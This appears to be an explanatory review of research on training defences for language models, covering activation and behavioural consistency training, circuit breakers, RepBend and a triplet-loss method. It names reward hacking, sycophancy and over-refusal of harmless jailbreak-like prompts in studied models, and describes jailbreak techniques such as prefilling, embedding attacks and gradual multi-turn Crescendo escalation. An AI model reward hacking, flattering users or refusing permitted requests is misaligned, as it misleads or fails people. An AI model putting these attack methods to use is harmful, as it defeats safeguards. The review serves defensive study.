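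These results do not support a general rule that every layer must be matched, and they also do not show that one layer is enough, because the last quarter of the network contains several layers. Gautam and colleagues did not test a single layer or the early layers alone, and did not repeat the ablation for ACT.

The choice of distance made the largest difference. MLP matching left a bias of 0.070 with cosine distance, 0.094 with smooth L1 (squared for small differences and linear for large ones), 0.164 with squared distance, and 0.358 with squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1. Gautam and colleagues attribute the last result to the scaling, which they say destroys useful differences in magnitude. This cannot be the reason, because cosine distance also ignores magnitude and gave the lowest bias. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance,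 so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. The poor result may instead come from the scale of the loss. If the code averages the squared distance over the thousands of units in an MLP, the loss becomes thousands of times smaller, and training may have been too weak.

Other evidence suggests that the activation penalties change activations in very similar ways. Gautam and colleagues measured the average shift in activations that each method caused in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 13, the shifts from ACT, MLP matching and attention matching had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's shift was nearly perpendicular to theirs. The researchers also repeated the 2025 experiment that tracked each method's loss while training with another, and again found that ACT and BCT produced different changes.

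Combining two activation penalties did not improve on the better one alone. That is unsurprising if both move the model in nearly the same direction.

In a final test, the researchers copied one residual-stream activation, at layer 26, from an ACT-trained model into the original model. On questions that only the trained model had answered correctly, this corrected 78% of the original model's answers. Copying an activation from a single late layer can therefore reproduce most of the effect of training. But copying from a later layer is closer to copying the answer itself, and at the last layer it would succeed by definition. Training with a penalty on layer 26 alone might work much less well.

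### When the two prompts have no matching tokens

ACT needs tokens that occur in both prompts but have different activations. A prefill attack provides none, because the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response and leaves the prompt unchanged. Prompt tokens cannot attend to later text, so their activations are identical with and without the attack, and the ACT loss is zero.

Gautam and colleagues trained on such pairs anyway. On Llama 3.1 8B, prefilling increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered. The increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and 0 after BCT. On Gemma 3 27B, it was 36 points before training, 80 after ACT and 0 after BCT. A loss of exactly zero cannot change the weights, so something else in the training must have made Gemma more vulnerable to prefilling.

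ACT can protect a model against prefilling, but the model cannot learn this protection from prefilled examples. The reasoning models that refused even after being given compliant reasoning had been trained with ACT on rewritten requests. Unlike prefilled text, rewritten requests change the activations at the end of the prompt, and the models carried the resulting tendency to refuse over to the prefilled text.

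ACT can also fail in long conversations. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, after which 62.4% of its responses to everyday prompts showed strong signs of frustration. BCT, trained on calm answers, lowered this to 0%, while ACT raised it to 89.6%. The ACT target is poorly defined here because most of the conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt. But ordinary instruction training also raised the rate, to 78.4%, so poorly defined targets may not explain the whole increase.

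### When the starting model behaves badly

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* measures how far consistency training reinforces bad behaviour. It applies this training to models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and compares their misbehaviour before and after.

They induced four kinds of misbehaviour. The first, reward hacking, means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. The second, emergent misalignment, is broadly harmful behaviour that follows narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice. In the third, the model relied on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. In the fourth, it confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The table covers 20 runs per method and behaviour, on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

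| Misbehaviour | ACT, runs that reduced it | ACT, average change | BCT, runs that reduced it | BCT, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Misleading cue | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

The training greatly reduced two kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not always make a badly behaved model worse. But ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, whereas in 2025 it had reduced it. BCT also increased sycophancy on average, though its results varied too much between runs to rule out chance.

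Five other methods, which train a model on selected or revised versions of its own responses, usually increased sycophancy too. Asking the model to improve its first draft raised sycophancy by 7.8 points on average, and having the model score its own answers raised it by 6.0. In a control that trained the model on its own unselected, unrevised answers, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points.

The researchers attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' 2025 results to a difference in the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used models that were usually not sycophantic on clean prompts, so copying that behaviour helped. The researchers' own models were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts. Comparisons between versions of Llama 3.1 support this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models, which had no general training as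 assistants, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

The task may be another reason. In one example, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 in the clean prompt, but in the wrapped prompt says they think it is 14 and asks whether that is right. To correct the user, the model has to compare 14 with the true answer, 7. If ACT makes the model ignore the 14, the model can no longer check it, and a model that tends to confirm answers may say yes. In the multiple-choice tests of 2025, by contrast, the model could ignore the user's suggestion and still answer the question.

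The researchers mainly explain their results by proposing that training on a model's own responses changes the general distribution of what it writes. That cannot directly explain the results for ACT, because ACT never trains on responses. The researchers also suggest that consistency training weakens misbehaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens misbehaviour that is stable. This fits the results for reward hacking and sycophancy, but they did not vary stability independently of other factors.

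### Does filtering the clean data prevent this?

As a safeguard in their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model originally refused. Such a filter requires a person or another model to judge which responses are acceptable, so it gives up part of the advantage of training without labels. If a model misbehaves on almost every clean prompt, the filter leaves almost nothing to train on.

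The filter does not guarantee a safer model either. Gautam and colleagues used it in their jailbreak experiments and kept between 65 and 175 of 400 requests, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B had refused nearly everything before training, yet attention matching raised attack success on ClearHarm from 6% to 27%. The clean examples were good, so the increase must have come from how training generalised.

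In another experiment, they compared BCT with and without a filter on the clean responses. They started with models whose harmful behaviour appeared mainly when a particular system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) was present. With that prompt, between 28.9% and 40.4% of responses to the test questions were misaligned, and without it almost none were. BCT trained the models to respond with the prompt as they did without it. This lowered the misaligned share to nearly zero with or without the filter, even though the filter removed more than a third of the 200 clean responses. But the result is weak evidence about models that, unlike these, usually misbehave on clean prompts. A better test would filter the training data for the deliberately sycophantic models, where ACT did the most harm.

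## Separating harmful from benign representations with a triplet loss

Activation matching teaches a language model to treat a jailbreak like the plain request behind it. Other defences train on content, moving the hidden representations of harmful text away from their original positions so that the model can't continue such text, whatever prompt led to it. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) does this with a triplet loss.

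Activation matching needs two wordings of the same request, while the triplet defence needs texts labelled harmful or benign. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a maths question, neither wording is harmful, so the triplet loss has no harmful text to separate from benign text. But if a model answers a harmful request when asked directly, activation matching preserves that behaviour, while the triplet loss is designed to remove it.

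### Circuit breakers and RepBend

The triplet defence builds on circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one with trainable low-rank adapters, and both read the same texts. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the representations of a benign text in the frozen and trained copies, and $u$ and $u'$ those of a harmful (unsafe) text. The loss is

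$$L_{\text{CB}} = c_r\,\|b' - b\| + c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(u', u)\big)$$

The first term keeps benign representations where they were. The second uses the cosine similarity between the new and old harmful representations, which starts at 1, and the term reaches zero once the two are perpendicular. The weight $c_s$ falls during training while $c_r$ rises. The loss acts at layers 10 and 20. A model trained this way often produces gibberish when an attack gets it to start a harmful answer.

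The loss acts on the representations of harmful responses, so it can also help against prefilling, where activation matching had nothing to train on. On Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues reduced the success rate of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%. The average success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaces the cosine term with a distance and adds two more terms:

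$$L_{\text{RB}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|b' - b\| - \alpha\,\|u' - u\| - \beta\, S + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}$$

$S$ is the average cosine similarity between the trained model's representations of different texts that contain harmful requests. Rewarding high similarity is meant to make the model respond to all these requests in a similar way, such as by refusing. The KL term penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on benign text. The loss is applied from layer 20 onwards, where Yousefpour and colleagues found it worked best.

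Like the prototype conformity loss, RepBend rewards distance without limit. Simko and colleagues say that training therefore needs careful stopping rules. Yousefpour and colleagues, who developed RepBend, also acknowledge that it is sometimes sensitive to the weights of the loss terms.

Both earlier losses are partly contrastive because they pull some pairs of representations together and push others apart. But neither directly pushes the trained model's representations of benign and harmful texts apart.

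| Pair of representations | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benign text, frozen and trained model | Pull | Pull | Pull |
| Same harmful text, frozen and trained model | Push | Push | Push |
| Different harmful texts, trained model | – | Pull | Pull |
| Benign and harmful texts, trained model | – | – | Push |

### The triplet loss step by step

Simko and colleagues use 10,000 ordinary conversations as benign examples, and 10,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. Each training step works as follows.

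1. Run a batch of benign and harmful texts through the frozen model and the trained copy. Record the activations at layers 20 to 31, the last twelve layers of Llama 3 8B.
2. Average the trained copy's harmful representations to get a single point, $\bar u'$.
3. Compute a benign term and a harmful term for each pair of texts:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \max\big(0,\ d(b', b) - d(b', \bar u') + m_b\big)$$

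$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(u', \bar u') - d(u', u) + m_h\big)$$

4. Add the averages of the two terms, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, to a KL term like RepBend's, with a weight of 0.9. Update only the adapters.

As in the triplet loss for faces, each term compares the distance to a positive with the distance to a negative. For a benign text, the positive is its own original representation, and the negative is the harmful average. For a harmful text, the positive is the harmful average, and the negative is its own original representation.

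The margins are $m_b = 500$ and $m_h = 1{,}500$. The distance $d$ weights Euclidean and cosine distance equally, but cosine distance is at most 2, so it has almost no effect next to margins this large.

In a simple example, the representations are points on a line. A benign text starts at 0 and a harmful one at 100. Partway through training, the benign text is at 20, the harmful text at 900 and the harmful average at 1,000. The harmful term is $100 - 800 + 1{,}500 = 800$, so training keeps pushing the harmful text away from its starting point. The benign term is $20 - 980 + 500 = -460$, which counts as zero. Once the harmful text reaches 1,700 and the average reaches 1,750, the harmful term is $50 - 1{,}600 + 1{,}500 = -50$, which also counts as zero, so the pushing stops.

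The benign term allows benign representations to drift. With the harmful average at 1,750, they could move from 0 to 625 before the term rose above zero, and they could move any distance in the opposite direction. Preserving the model's ordinary behaviour therefore depends mostly on the KL term.

The model may also still have its harmful knowledge when the harmful term is zero. Adding the same vector of length 2,000 to every harmful representation would satisfy the margin if the representations were not too spread out, but it would preserve all the differences between them. Later layers might be able to use those differences. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a RepBend model relearned harmful content when fine-tuned on unsafe data.

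### Adversarial hard negatives

A harmful text may not produce the same activations during training as in a successful attack. Simko and colleagues therefore train a second version of the defence with adversarial hard negative mining. A hard negative is a negative example that is easily confused with a positive, in this case a harmful representation that resembles a benign one.

To find such representations, the defence inserts a small linear module at a random layer between 0 and 20 and trains it to change the activations there so that the model produces a given harmful answer. The defence then trains on a mix of 30% these representations and 70% ordinary harmful ones. Every 30 steps, a new module at another random layer replaces the old one. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attack changes hidden activations instead of the prompt.

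### Results on Llama

The evaluation on Llama 3 8B used three attacks. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. REINFORCE-GCG is a 2025 variant with a different objective. The embedding attack optimises the model's input vectors directly instead of searching for tokens, and requires access to the model's weights. The table gives attack success rates under two automated judges, HarmBench (HB) and StrongREJECT (SR).

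| Defence | GCG, HB | GCG, SR | REINFORCE-GCG, HB | REINFORCE-GCG, SR | Embedding, HB | Embedding, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 18.75% | 52.50% | 40.00% | 100% | 90.24% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.86% | 1.43% | 13.75% | 3.75% | 90.24% | 29.27% |
| RepBend | 2.86% | 0% | 11.25% | 6.25% | 73.17% | 39.02% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet, hard negatives | 0% | 0% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

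Neither text-based attack succeeded against the basic triplet version. But each attack had only one attempt per request, and zero successes on 80 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. An adaptive attack on this defence would also try to keep the model's activations away from the harmful average, and none of the attacks did this.

In their introduction, Simko and colleagues claim that attack success fell from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. The first result comes from testing the version with hard negatives on StrongREJECT, and the second from testing the version without them on HarmBench, so no single trained model achieved both.

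The embedding test covered 41 harmful requests. Against the basic triplet version, 27 attacks succeeded according to HarmBench and five according to StrongREJECT. HarmBench's classifier labels each response as harmful or not, and Simko and colleagues say the label tends to depend on the first few words. StrongREJECT scores each response from 0 to 1, and they count any score above 0.5 as a success. The attack forces the model to start with an agreeable phrase, so HarmBench may count a response as harmful even if the rest is nonsense.

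This explanation is plausible, but the table they cite for an example of such a response instead shows RepBend's answers to arithmetic problems. They also don't report having people check the disputed responses. The StrongREJECT figure is probably closer to the share of attacks that yield usable harmful information, while the HarmBench figure suggests the attack often gets the model to begin complying.

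The earlier defences did far worse in Simko and colleagues' tests than in their developers' own. Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against circuit breakers on Llama. Averages from Yousefpour and colleagues imply about 24% for the same public model, and Simko and colleagues measured 90.24%. All three used HarmBench's classifier. For RepBend, the success rate was 3.33% in its developers' test and 73.17% in Simko and colleagues' test. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had already disputed the robustness claims for circuit breakers.

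Some of the increase comes from trying six attack settings on each request and keeping the most harmful result. On average, a single setting succeeded 38.67% of the time against circuit breakers, 24.50% against RepBend and 23.83% against the triplet version, so under HarmBench the triplet version was hardly better than RepBend against a single setting. The most effective setting also varied between defences. One setting succeeded against RepBend only 2% of the time and another 37%, so testing with only the first would have made RepBend look almost immune. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings might raise the triplet figures too.

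### What the negative pairs add

There is only weak evidence that pushing the representations of benign and harmful texts apart improves robustness. Simko and colleagues trained versions of the defence with some comparisons removed and repeated the embedding attack.

| Version | Successes out of 41, HB | Successes out of 41, SR |
|---|---|---|
| No pull between harmful texts, no push from benign ones | 38 | 9 |
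| Pull between harmful texts only | 32 | 3 |
| Both (the basic triplet version) | 27 | 5 |
| Both, with hard negatives | 31 | 2 |

Adding the pull between harmful texts lowered both counts by six. Adding the push between benign and harmful texts lowered one count by five, raised the other by two, and removed the one successful GCG attack. The differences are small, and there are no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

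The comparison also changes two things at once. Without the distance to the harmful average, the benign term becomes $d(b', b) + 500$, which is never zero, so it acts as an ordinary consistency penalty that always holds benign representations in place. Adding the distance therefore pushes benign representations away from the harmful average but also weakens this constraint.

Hard negatives reduced the number of successful embedding attacks from five to two under StrongREJECT but raised it from 27 to 31 under HarmBench. REINFORCE-GCG, which had failed against the basic version, succeeded on three of 80 requests under HarmBench. Training with hard negatives took up to 12 hours on one high-end GPU.

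Simko and colleagues also tested whether the defence carries over to different wordings. They changed the capitalisation of harmful texts at random or translated them, then calculated the ratio of how far training had moved the altered text's representation to how far it had moved the original's. A ratio of 1 means that both moved equally far. Using Euclidean distance, the lowest ratio for each text averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for both triplet versions. The triplet loss therefore generalises somewhat better across wordings, although it never trains on matched pairs of them. However, the ratio measures movement, and a representation can move far without making the model refuse.

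### Mistral, general ability and unnecessary refusals

On Mistral 7B, which defence is better depends on the judge. Under HarmBench, embedding attacks succeeded 97.56% of the time against the triplet version and 85.37% against circuit breakers. Under StrongREJECT, the figures were 34.15% and 41.46%. The triplet version used the same settings as on Llama. Its margins are absolute distances, so they may not suit a model whose activations differ in size.

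Triplet training hardly changed the models' general ability. The basic triplet version took Llama's score from 63.72% to 63.85% on MMLU and from 75.36% to 74.30% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The changes on Mistral were just as small. RepBend lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 49.05%, with some answers turning into nonsense halfway through, but did not lower Mistral's.

These tests contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, which a defence based on content seems most likely to get wrong. Yousefpour and colleagues tested harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. The original Llama model answered 92.0% of them, RepBend 89.2% and the public circuit-breaker model only 52.4%. Simko and colleagues report no such test. Their benign training data consists of ordinary conversations, so their model could learn to separate texts partly by whether they look like a jailbreak.

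### Why conversations get past circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on which attack elicits it, so their defence should also stop unseen attacks. They claim robustness only for single requests, and an analysis of longer conversations casts doubt on their argument.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless-looking questions and builds gradually on the model's answers. They automated it for ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.

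To find out why, they took five successful conversations and varied how much of each came before the final harmful answer, which they kept fixed. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish harmful from benign answers to single requests. For the circuit-breaker model, it was 99.9% accurate on new single requests. On the Crescendo answers, it generally labelled fewer words as harmful when more of the conversation was included. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, it labelled a much larger share of the same answer as harmful.

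The representation of a harmful answer therefore depends on what came before it. After a gradual conversation, it resembles the representations of benign text that the model was trained to preserve, so the circuit breaker does not activate. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the accumulated context seems to matter more than the division into turns.

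Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the classifier may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness. They also analysed only five conversations and one kind of attack. But the attack's high success rate doesn't depend on the classifier, and it shows that protection against single requests did not extend well to conversations.

Simko and colleagues did not test the triplet defence on multi-turn attacks. It may well be vulnerable to them too, since it also learns what counts as harmful from its training examples. Its benign examples come from a collection of multi-turn conversations, while each harmful example is a single request and answer. This difference could even teach the model to treat a long conversation as a sign of benign content.

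Related defences designed for conversations can do better. One example is X-Boundary, which modifies the circuit-breaker losses. It reduced the first-attempt success rate of the multi-turn attacks in *MultiBreak* (2026) against Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* extends the approach to reasoning models, using a contrastive loss and reinforcement learning to separate safe from unsafe chains of reasoning.
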